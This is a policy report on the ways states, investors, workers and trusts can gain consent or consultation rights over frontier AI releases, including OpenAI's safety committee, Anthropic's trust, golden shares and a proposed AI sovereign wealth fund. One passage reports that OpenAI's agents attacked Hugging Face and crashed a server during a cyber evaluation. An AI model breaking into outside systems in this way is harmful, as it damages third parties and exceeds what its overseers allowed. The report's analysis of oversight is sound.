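Consultation and consent rights are also the two main ways that company lawyers give an outsider a say in a company's decisions. Investors use both to protect their money. At OpenAI, two state attorneys general have relied on both to give safety more weight in release decisions.

### How investors gain a say

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. Section 141(a) of Delaware's company law provides that a company's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding charter) provides otherwise. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Court of Chancery Imposes Limits on Internal Governance Arrangements* (2024) describes the section as a bedrock of the statute. Shareholders elect the directors but normally cannot tell them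 what to do.

Large investors often negotiate additional consultation or consent rights. Suppose an AI company sells 5% of its shares to a fund that worries about expensive acquisitions. Their agreement could require the company to give ten days' notice of any acquisition above $100 million and to discuss it with the fund. If the company gave notice on 1 March, the fund could argue that the price was too high, but the company could still go ahead on 11 March. If the agreement instead required the fund's written consent, the fund could block the acquisition. It could also offer its consent in return for something unrelated, such as a seat on the board.

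The difference also affects the fund's legal position after a breach. If the company skips a promised consultation, the fund will struggle to show that it lost anything, because the company could have consulted it and gone ahead anyway. The fund has a much better case for a court order blocking the purchase if the company ignores a consent right.

### The Moelis case and section 122(18)

In 2014, the day before the investment bank Moelis & Company went public, its founder, Ken Moelis, signed an agreement with it that kept much of his control. According to Troutman Pepper's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Common Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024), the board needed his prior written consent for 18 categories of action, including borrowing, issuing shares, paying dividends and dissolving the company. The board also had to recommend people he chose for a majority of its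 seats. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Rejects Validity of “New Wave” Stockholder Agreement Terms* (2024) notes that founders more often keep control through shares with extra votes.

A pension fund that owned shares in the bank sued. In February 2024 Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, held that most of these provisions were void because they gave Moelis authority that section 141(a) reserves for the board. Many other companies had similar agreements, and the Delaware General Assembly responded with *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), which the governor signed on 17 July, less than five months after the ruling.

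The act added section 122(18) to the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which lets a company promise a current or prospective shareholder, by contract, that it will not take specified actions, or that it will take them only with the approval of "1 or more persons or bodies". The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2024) explains that the legislature placed the rule in the list of a company's powers and that it applies despite section 141(a). The company must receive something in return, though the board decides how much is enough. The contract can't contain anything that would be unlawful in the company's charter. If the company breaks its promise, the shareholder has the usual remedies for breach of contract.

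The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision on 20 January 2026, but on narrow grounds. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, explain that Moelis could lawfully have put the same rights in the bank's charter. The rights were therefore at most voidable, meaning that a shareholder could challenge them but could lose that chance by waiting too long. The pension fund had waited nine years. The court did not decide whether the provisions were valid, and Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) adds that it avoided interpreting section 122(18).

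Under the new section 122(18), a state that bought a few ordinary shares in a frontier developer could negotiate a contract requiring its approval before each release, without needing a golden share. A private investor's contract may also be able to name a testing institute such as CAISI as the approver, since the statute's list of possible approvers includes directors and shareholders but does not appear to be closed. No court has ruled on that reading. The developer would have to agree to any such contract, so the section does not give a state the power to impose an approval requirement.

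### The Dutch works council

Dutch law gives employees a right to be consulted that a company cannot refuse. The *Works Councils Act*, translated by the Netherlands' Social and Economic Council (SER, 2024), requires an employer with at least 50 workers to set up a works council, which the staff elect from among themselves. The employer must ask for the council's advice on 14 kinds of decision, including takeovers, major investments, large loans and important new technology.

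Suppose a Dutch company wants to build a €500 million data centre. It must send its works council the plan in writing, with its reasons, the expected consequences for staff and its proposals for dealing with those consequences. The two sides must meet at least once before the council gives its advice. If the council advises against the project because the debt could endanger jobs, and the company decides on 20 October to build anyway, the company must explain in writing why it rejected the advice. It must then wait until 20 November before starting work, unless the council waives the delay.

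The council can use that month to appeal to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialised division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. It must show that the employer, weighing the interests involved, could not reasonably have reached the decision. The judges may order the employer to withdraw all or part of the decision, reverse specified consequences or stop carrying it out. They can also suspend the project while they consider the case. However, they may not infringe rights that third parties have already acquired, so an employer that has signed a construction contract may be hard to stop. The month's wait prevents the employer from making such commitments before the council can go to court.

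The employer needs the works council's consent for a separate list of decisions, mostly ones that directly concern staff, such as rules on working hours, pay systems, training and employee monitoring. If the council refuses, the employer can ask a judge for permission, which the judge may give only if the refusal is unreasonable or if important organisational, economic or social reasons require the decision. Dutch employees therefore have more power over monitoring systems than over the sale of the company.

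### What makes a company listen

The employer must ask for the council's advice while it "can still significantly affect the decision", but the act sets no deadline for giving it. The council at eScience, a Dutch research organisation, had six weeks to advise on a reorganisation. According to the law firm De Clercq, the two sides argued over confidentiality and missing financial information, and management decided before the council had answered, citing a shortage of cash. The Enterprise Chamber held the employer primarily responsible. A fixed period would be easier to plan around, but it would reward an employer that supplied its documents late.

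An employer that consults its works council too late can sometimes correct the mistake. Micro Focus, a software company, began negotiating dismissals before it consulted its Dutch works council. It then paused the talks, held several meetings and improved the dismissal terms at the council's request. Ploum's *Informing the works council during the consultation process* reports that the court considered this enough to give the council real influence. Ploum's *A look back at Dutch co-determination law in 2025* explains that the company still lost because it had cited a worldwide cost-cutting plan without showing what the plan meant for the Dutch business, which made its decision unreasonable.

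International groups also dispute whether they need to consult at all. *The Obligation to Consult the Works Council in International Restructurings* (Bakker, 2026) describes a ruling of 6 May 2026 against a company in the Decathlon sports group. The company had called the reorganisation of its design team a limited adjustment within the group, but the court found that it was a major change and required consultation. A European regulator could face the same argument from an American developer whose headquarters had already decided to release a model.

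The duty to give reasons lets a court review a decision without making the decision itself. In 2024 the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences decided to phase out research on monkeys against its works council's advice. Houthoff's *Enterprise Chamber case law on the right of prior advice* (2025) reports that the court found the decision manifestly unreasonable because the academy had relied mainly on principle, had not shown that it considered alternatives, and had not justified its timetable. The court ordered a new, properly reasoned decision, which could still end the research. The case also shows that review can delay ethically motivated restrictions as well as risky expansions.

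The academy's case was the only works council application the court granted that year. It dismissed five others. Works councils filed 18 applications in 2024 and withdrew 11 of them, eight before a hearing and three afterwards. Houthoff explains that councils often file to strengthen their position in negotiations and withdraw once they reach an agreement. The low success rate in court is therefore a poor measure of how much influence the appeal gives them. No published figures show how many withdrawn cases led to a better decision rather than, for example, a larger severance payment.

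Employers still have wide freedom to set policy. Eurofound's *Works councils and their right of appeal* reports that works councils gained the right to appeal in 1979 and had conspicuous success against strategic decisions in 1998. It adds that even those rulings were arguably not a fundamental attack on employers' freedom. The court mostly checks whether the employer followed the procedure and weighed the interests sensibly.

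Works council cases took an average of 150 days in 2024. If the council in the data-centre example appealed on 20 November, it might wait until 19 April for a judgment, five months after the compulsory delay had ended. Building could begin in the meantime unless the judges ordered a freeze. A similar procedure for AI would need faster judgments, because a newer model might replace the disputed one within five months. If the Dutch rules had applied to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI would have had to justify the release in writing, then wait a month while AISI decided whether to go to court.

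### What happens to investment and performance

Critics of worker representation worry that once a company has bought equipment it can't easily sell, employees will use their influence to demand a larger share of profits. A company that expects this may invest less, which economists call the hold-up problem. The best evidence comes from Germany, because it has both works councils and worker-elected directors.

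*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) studied a change in German law. From August 1994, newly founded stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees no longer had to reserve a third of their supervisory board seats for workers, while most older ones of that size still did. The paper compared companies founded shortly before and after the change, and found no effect on wages and no sign that worker directors reduced investment. If anything, companies with worker directors built up more capital. This evidence is unusually good because a company's founding date had little to do with how well it would later perform.

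Studies of works councils have found similar results. *Do Works Councils Inhibit Investment?* (Addison, Schank and colleagues, 2007) followed German workplaces over time and found no evidence that investment fell when a council formed or rose when one dissolved. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) examined a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. It reports that the law slightly increased productivity, capital per worker and companies' chances of survival.

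The least favourable major result comes from *Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (Gorton and Schmid, 2004), which found that German companies whose workers held half the supervisory board seats traded at a 31% discount to those whose workers held a third. But German law requires equal representation mainly in companies with more than 2,000 employees, so it is hard to separate the effect of the extra seats from that of company size. A lower share price also doesn't prove that a company is less productive, because workers may receive more of what it earns.

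Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) reviewed this literature in *What Does Codetermination Do?* and concluded that the effects on companies and workers are mostly zero or small and positive. One of their explanations is that the laws give workers little real authority. Even on boards with equal numbers of worker and shareholder representatives, the shareholders' side normally has the casting vote. Consultation appears to place little burden on companies partly because management can usually do what it wants afterwards.

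These studies support consulting people who know the company and depend on its success. An official who reviews a frontier model has neither that knowledge nor that stake, and may lose more from approving a dangerous model than from delaying a safe one. None of the studies measured safety, so they are better evidence that a company can bear the cost of consultation than that consultation would prevent an AI accident.

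### OpenAI's conditions

Two attorneys general were able to intervene in OpenAI's restructuring because of the company's history as a charity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, and OpenAI's stated beneficiary is all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings began reviewing the restructuring on 9 October 2024. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but changed the plan after Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened. In late October 2025, both agreed not to object to the revised plan.

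OpenAI's nonprofit still appoints the directors of the new for-profit company, and it must approve a sale of the company or a change to its mission. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest power over releases. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security decisions. The committee can order more safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. This is a consent right in the sense used for investors, but a committee of the nonprofit's directors holds it, not the state.

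The California attorney general has a weaker right. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a weakening of its right to appoint directors or a headquarters outside California. He can hire experts to examine the proposal at the nonprofit's expense, and the period does not begin until he has all the material facts. If the nonprofit sent a complete notice at 6 p.m. on Friday 4 December 2026, it would count as filed on Monday 7 December, and the nonprofit could not agree to the change before 28 December. The agreement does not let him forbid the change, but the notice period gives him three weeks to prepare a lawsuit. The agreement also doesn't require OpenAI to notify him before it releases a model, and neither do the commitments that Delaware announced.

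Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, said in court testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He reported no resistance from the company. This is better evidence of influence on releases than exists for most outside reviewers, though the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

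The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how a committee with a veto can still miss an important decision. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server, the company patched it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security" decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee had a right to approve the evaluations.

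The committee also depends on the company it supervises. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had their own staff, although the company must supply the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. Kolter was the only director on the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's. OpenAI had to appoint a second within a year of the restructuring, but had not done so when the group published its assessment in September 2026. A director who sits on both boards may legally consider only the mission when deciding on safety, but will find it hard to set aside the company's sales targets.

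### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave a similar role to a body with no connection to the state. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a group of five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security.

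The trust's power comes from a special class of shares that lets it elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three. Anthropic confirms in the prospectus for its 2026 share sale that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board.

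Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and ordinary shareholders will hold the other 49.9%. This gives the co-founders the largest say in electing the directors whom the trust does not choose. Each founder who stays has one vote on how to use the share, so Dario Amodei cannot control it alone.

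The trust has no general veto over releases, only a narrow approval right under Anthropic's safety policy, which Anthropic wrote and can change. It also cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit points out. If the trustees wanted to stop a dangerous release that the board supported, they would have to persuade their directors or replace them, and the new majority would then have to overrule management. That might take only days if the trustees acted together, but they would first have to know about the danger.

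In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the company's trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. By then, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, making it harder for new shareholders to take over the board quickly.

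The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, an official in the first Trump White House. The trust's independence from the state protects it from the kind of political pressure that the Defense Department put on Anthropic. That independence also means that no government official has a right to information from the trust or a say in whom it appoints.

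### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
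- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and ensures that the company acts on them.

The accord covers training as well as release, so a company that followed it would have had to monitor the OpenAI evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. But it gives the government no right to test a model, see an audit report or delay a launch, and it does not require the companies to notify officials. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and give it a narrow task.

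The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX attending for xAI, and announced deadlines. According to Reuters, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards should be in place and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance.

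Under this timetable, the auditors could start a month before the standards exist. That would be useful if the companies let them help write the standards. Otherwise, the first audits might measure each company against rules it chose itself. The accord probably changes least at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had board-level safety committees. OpenAI's committee also has explicit power to halt a release, which the accord does not require.

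The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust problems, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A statute could protect competitors that cooperate on safety, but the signatories said only that it "may make sense" to turn their commitments into law over time.

### Who could enforce these promises

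| Arrangement | Who could act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's conditions | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Sue OpenAI for breaking its commitments |
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees | Replace a majority of the directors |
| Anthropic's public purpose | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Sue directors who fail to balance the interests the law names |
| White House accord | Nobody under the accord itself | Regulators could use existing laws against a company that misled the public |

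OpenAI's conditions are the easiest to enforce. Disputes under California's agreement go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. Jennings and Bonta also planned quarterly monitoring. "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit", Jennings told Delaware Public Media (2025). An attorney general would have a clear case if OpenAI abolished the committee or ignored its order to halt a model. It would be much harder to challenge the committee's approval of a model that later caused harm, because the agreement requires a review process but does not require the committee to reach the right decision.

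Attorneys general in states outside the restructuring agreements have fewer legal powers over OpenAI and would have to rely on other laws, such as consumer protection laws. In August 2026, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

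At Anthropic, shareholders can sue if directors neglect the company's public purpose. In a listed company, Delaware law requires them to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reports, 2% would be worth $30 billion, so the $2 million alternative lets far more investors sue. They would still be unlikely to win, because directors meet their duty if they make an informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. A shareholder could also use the same duty to argue that Anthropic had given profits too little weight. People harmed by a model can't sue under this rule unless they own enough stock.

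Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes it as voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could still act if a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls. It has already opened an investigation into several AI companies under existing law. A company that openly dropped its auditor would face much less risk of a deception claim, but it would have to explain the decision to a White House that had recently used export controls against one of the signatories.

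## The state as shareholder: golden shares and equity stakes

A government can also gain a say in a company by owning part of it. Since January 2025, American departments have committed $30.8 billion to 49 deals involving equity or something similar, according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Governance Gaps Show Why Critical Tech Companies Need a National Security* (2026). The government has announced no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, but President Trump, Sam Altman and Senator Bernie Sanders have all raised the idea. Whether a stake would give officials any influence over model releases depends more on the rights attached to the shares than on how many the state owns.

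### How one share can carry a veto

Ordinary shareholders are entitled to profits and votes in proportion to their holdings. Companies can also create special classes of share, such as golden shares, with different rights set out in their charters.

Suppose a company has a billion ordinary shares and one golden share, and its charter requires the golden shareholder's written consent to sell a factory. Even if the ordinary shareholders voted unanimously to sell, the sale couldn't go ahead without that consent. A state that held 5% of the ordinary shares instead of the golden share would lose 95 to 5 if every other shareholder voted to sell.

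A golden share mostly gives its holder the power to block decisions. The holder can stop the company from selling a factory but can't make it buy new machines, unless the charter also requires the holder's consent for cutting investment.

Golden shares became common in Britain in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government sold utilities, telecoms operators and defence companies but wanted to keep some control over them. Other European governments copied the idea, according to *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from the European Corporate Governance Institute.

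### The US Steel veto

The best-known American golden share dates from June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel for about $14.9 billion. President Biden had blocked the purchase, and Trump had promised to do the same. But Trump then allowed it in return for a national security agreement and a single preferred share. The share apparently carries no claim on profits, S&P Global reports, but it lets the government appoint a director.

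Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the charter the company filed at the time. It required the government's consent for ten kinds of decision:

| Decision | Limits on the veto |
|---|---|
| Closing, idling or selling a plant | Until 18 June 2027 for Granite City in Illinois and 18 June 2035 for the others; temporary idling exempt |
| Cutting employees' base pay | Until 18 June 2030 |
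| Reducing or delaying promised investment | Subject to permits |
| Charging well below the market price | Applies below 85% of a published index, averaged over six months |
| Buying a competing American business | Material purchases only |
| Changing how it obtains raw materials and steel | Material changes only, with exceptions |
| Taking direct financial aid from the Japanese government | Commercial loans and research aid exempt |
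| Departing from the government's advice on trade cases | None |
| Changing its name, leaving Pittsburgh or moving its legal home abroad | None |
| Changing the charter | Changes foreseen in the security agreement exempt |

Some of these vetoes cover ordinary business decisions, such as pricing. If the steel index averaged $800 a ton over six months, US Steel could not charge an average of less than $680 without consent. Under the charter, anything done without the required consent is void.

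While Trump is president, the consent must come from him or someone he names. At any other time, it must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments, as Spotlight PA (2025) reports. Techdirt objects that this gives one politician personal control that should belong to agencies with expertise and continuity. Trump partly met that objection on 20 November by delegating the veto to William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department under secretary (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). He also appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer at the department, as the government's director, but he kept the right to change both appointments.

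By then the veto had already had an effect. In early September 2025 US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City. *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Trump used his power under the share to keep the plant running. The White House's account was slightly different, describing an intervention "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority" (Transport Topics, 2025). On 19 September the company announced that it would keep supplying slabs to the plant. It said its goal had been to maintain flexibility (The Japan Times, 2025).

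A threat was therefore enough, and the public record shows no formal refusal. US Steel could perhaps have argued that its plan was only a temporary idling, which the charter exempts, but it reversed its decision before anyone tested that argument. The company also faced pressure beyond the golden share, and Representative Nikki Budzinski of Illinois credited a public campaign for the reversal.

A frontier developer's charter could contain a similar list that includes "releasing a model above a stated capability". That would give the government a full consent right over such releases without a licensing statute. However, the clause making forbidden acts void would work less well than it does for a steel company, because a judge can reverse the sale of a plant but not the publication of weights. To prevent publication, the government would have to learn of the release beforehand and get a court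 order in time. US Steel's list contains no general right to information, so the government depends on its one director and whatever the security agreement provides.

### Intel's larger and weaker stake

Two months after the US Steel deal, the government converted grants under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, into a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel at $20.47 a share. The stake gave the government a large economic interest but almost no power, since Observer reports that it came without a board seat or information rights and that the government agreed to vote with Intel's board. Before the deal was final, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that non-voting shares would keep the government from meddling in the business, according to Fortune (2025).

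The government's shares in Intel would give it no way to object if the board decided to close a factory. Observer criticises this arrangement, pointing out that private investors investing this much would normally negotiate consent and information rights.

Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the stake cost $8.9 billion, rose to as much as $61 billion and had fallen back to about $41 billion by October 2026. The government has also lost money on such investments. It put nearly $50 billion into General Motors during the financial crisis for about 60% of the company, and lost roughly $10 billion when it sold.

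Intel's case also suggests that a shareholder can have influence without using its votes. Fortune noted that some analysts wondered whether companies would order more Intel chips to please the president. An AI developer partly owned by the government might gain customers in the same way, even if its models were not the best or safest.

### Proposals for AI companies

In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) asks which forms of ownership would spread AI's economic gains and which would strengthen public oversight. The three main American ideas differ on these questions.

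OpenAI's idea is about sharing gains. In early July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested giving the public 5% of OpenAI and having every other leading American developer contribute the same share. At the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round, 5% would be worth $42.6 billion. The model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. If a national fund paid out 5% of its value each year, OpenAI's contribution would provide about $2.1 billion, or roughly $6 for each American. The payments would be too small to notice unless the other developers joined, and none has said it would.

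OpenAI's reported talks with Washington about a 5% stake were at an early stage, and a deal might need an act of Congress. OpenAI would donate the shares, but the parties had not settled what votes the shares would carry or who would run the fund that would hold them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Even with ordinary votes, a 5% holder would have little influence, because OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the company's directors. As reported, the plan would give the government a share of profits but no say over releases. The government would need a separate consent right over releases, which OpenAI has not publicly offered.

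Senator Sanders wants the state to get money from large AI companies and control over them. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June, would make them issue new shares to the state until it owned half of each company. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100, which would halve its existing owners' stakes. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI revenue, including chipmakers, data-centre operators and makers of advanced robots. It counts a model developer's business only if training the model took at least 10²⁵ operations.

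A seven-member commission would cast the state's votes and choose as many directors as the shares allowed. The president would pick the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and could dismiss them only for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct. Their aims would include public safety, workers' welfare and fair competition. The directors they chose could put these aims ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for it.

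Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to create an AI sovereign wealth fund would give the state a good deal of influence over model releases, though the text doesn't mention them. According to his office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the commission would use its votes to "block decisions that hurt the American people". In an earlier newspaper article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the public equal representation on each company's board.

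If the public's directors held half the seats on a developer's board, their power over releases would depend on who normally approves a release. If the board must approve it, the public's directors can block it with a tied vote. If management can release models by itself, the same directors would need one more vote to stop it. To give the public a veto, a law would have to require a board vote on every major release.

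Two details of the bill could make safety harder to pursue. The state would receive half of every class of share. Read literally, that includes the special shares that Anthropic's trust uses to elect directors, so the trust might no longer be able to replace the board without the commission's help. The bill also forbids the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct. If the commission made OpenAI and Anthropic each wait two months before releasing a new model, so that neither gained from the other's delay, either company's shareholders could argue that the commission had broken this rule.

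Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but the general idea has wider support. The bill's findings quote Anthropic as proposing a public fund that could "shape the sector's behavior" as well as share its wealth, which goes further than a dividend. Fortune (2026) contrasts Sanders's compulsory transfer with the voluntary donations of perhaps 1% to 5% that people in the industry had in mind.

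Trump has been enthusiastic but vague. In June he said that giving the public a share of AI companies would be "a beautiful thing" and would make people rich, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that", when an interviewer asked in October whether the government might take stakes in the two companies. He firmly rejected nationalising them, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

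Trump has not specified a percentage, voting rights or board seats, so his remarks could lead to an equity stake like the one in Intel or a golden share like the one in US Steel. His stated interest has mostly been financial. His administration is divided. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said he hoped the government would not own parts of AI companies, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes in AI*. Michael would rather enforce existing laws after something goes wrong.

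### When the reviewer owns part of the company

Suppose the government owned 5% of OpenAI and its reviewers wanted to hold back a new model for a month. If the delay lowered the company's value by 1%, or $8.52 billion, the government's stake would lose $426 million, about 28 times CAISI's 2026 budget. The 1% is an assumption, and a short delay might cost less, as FutureSearch's median forecast for Anthropic after the June export ban suggests.

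The government already has a financial interest in every profitable company because it taxes corporate profits. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, a delay that reduced OpenAI's taxable profit by $1 billion would reduce Treasury revenue by $210 million. A 5% stake would add $39.5 million to that loss, its share of the remaining $790 million, while a 50% stake would add $395 million. By this measure, a small holding makes the conflict of interest only slightly worse. But tax receipts arrive slowly and nobody links them to a particular release, whereas a listed company's share price can drop within minutes of an announcement.

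$426 million is also trivial for a government that spends trillions a year, but individual officials may care about it much more than the government as a whole should. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that Trump pointed to the Intel deal and said he "should be a stockbroker". An official who reports to a president with that view may hesitate to announce a delay.

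But an owner also loses money in an accident. If a badly tested model led to a disaster that halved OpenAI's value, the 5% stake would lose $21.3 billion, 50 times as much as it lost from the month's delay. A government acting purely as an investor would therefore accept the delay if it lowered the chance of such a disaster by more than two percentage points. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the stake, because a larger stake increases both losses in the same proportion.

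This reply works for accidents whose cost falls mainly on the company. Suppose the same disaster also did $2 trillion of damage to other people. The total loss would be $2.426 trillion, and a delay costing $8.52 billion would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by only about 0.35 percentage points. A delay that lowered it by one point would then be worthwhile for the public but not for a shareholder. The state could lose no more than $42.6 billion on its shares, however large the damage, so ownership is weakest as a safety incentive for the catastrophes that worry people most about frontier models.

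The government would have paid nothing for its shares, and Sanders's office says that AI companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. But a fund that pays dividends to every American would give millions of people a reason to dislike delays, and they would notice a smaller cheque sooner than a slightly lower risk of disaster.

Uneven ownership would also give the government a financial reason to favor some developers over others. If it owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, delaying an Anthropic model could send customers to OpenAI and raise the value of the government's stake. Altman's plan for equal stakes in all the leading developers would remove most of this temptation. But it would not protect a newcomer outside the fund, whose success would reduce the value of the government's stakes. The American Action Forum warns that companies could use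 the government's presence on their boards to lobby for rules that keep new competitors out.

In the United States, the reviewers are already involved in the negotiations. Altman reportedly raised the 5% idea with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who both played a part in the Fable 5 case. The report of the talks appeared six days after OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6. According to Tom's Hardware, Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release that model without prior approval. If true, this makes OpenAI's cooperation look less voluntary.

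A company in this position might offer shares hoping for easier treatment, and officials might prolong a review to get a better offer. There is no evidence that either happened, and Altman had first suggested a public stake in early 2025, long before the dispute over releases. But Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that developers may want the state as a shareholder partly as insurance against regulation.

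In the closely related field of chip exports, Nvidia and AMD have already agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. On $1 billion of sales, the government would receive $150 million if it approved the exports and nothing if it refused. This creates a stronger conflict of interest than a 5% shareholding, because the payment depends directly on the reviewer's decision.

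US Steel's golden share, which carries no claim on profits, gives officials control without a financial reason to approve anything, though they can still use it for political ends, such as saving a particular plant. Intel's shares give officials a financial interest but no formal control. If the aim is safer releases, the golden share is the better design, provided that its holder must give reasons and meet deadlines. A government could combine it with a public fund that only collects dividends, but the fund's managers should have no part in reviewing models.

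### What European courts allowed

European governments have used golden shares to keep vetoes over privately owned companies, and courts have mostly ruled against them. EU law protects the free movement of capital between countries. The EU's Court of Justice treats a golden share as a restriction on that freedom, because investors may pay less for a company, or not invest at all, if a minister can overrule its owners. To justify the share, a government must show that it serves an overriding public interest, does not discriminate and goes no further than necessary.

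ECGI counts 18 European Court of Justice rulings on golden shares between 2000 and 2013, in which the Court upheld only two arrangements. In 2002 it accepted that Belgium could keep special rights over energy companies to protect the country's supplies, because those rights were limited in scope and open to effective review by judges. It rejected Britain's golden share in the airport operator BAA. In a 2007 case about Volkswagen, it held that special rights could restrict investment even if the state never used them.

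The US Steel golden share would have trouble passing this test. It lists specific decisions, which helps, but the published consent clause sets no standard for refusing and no deadline, and it doesn't require the government to give reasons. A European government's golden share in an AI developer would be more likely to pass if the veto covered only releases above a defined level of danger and the company could appeal.

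The best figures in ECGI's briefing on how much investment golden shares prevent come from a 2005 study by the consultancy Oxera for the European Commission. British golden shares had stopped any investor from holding more than 15% of the votes in water and regional electricity companies. Within two years after those shares expired, buyers acquired all but one of the 12 electricity companies, paying well above the previous share prices.

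The timing is good evidence that the golden shares had kept buyers away and held prices down. It is weaker evidence that the companies had built fewer power lines, since a takeover changes who owns the existing equipment. A 15% voting cap blocks nearly every takeover, while a veto over dangerous model releases would leave most of an investor's rights intact. Investors in an AI developer would probably worry more about an unpredictable holder of the golden share than about the veto itself.

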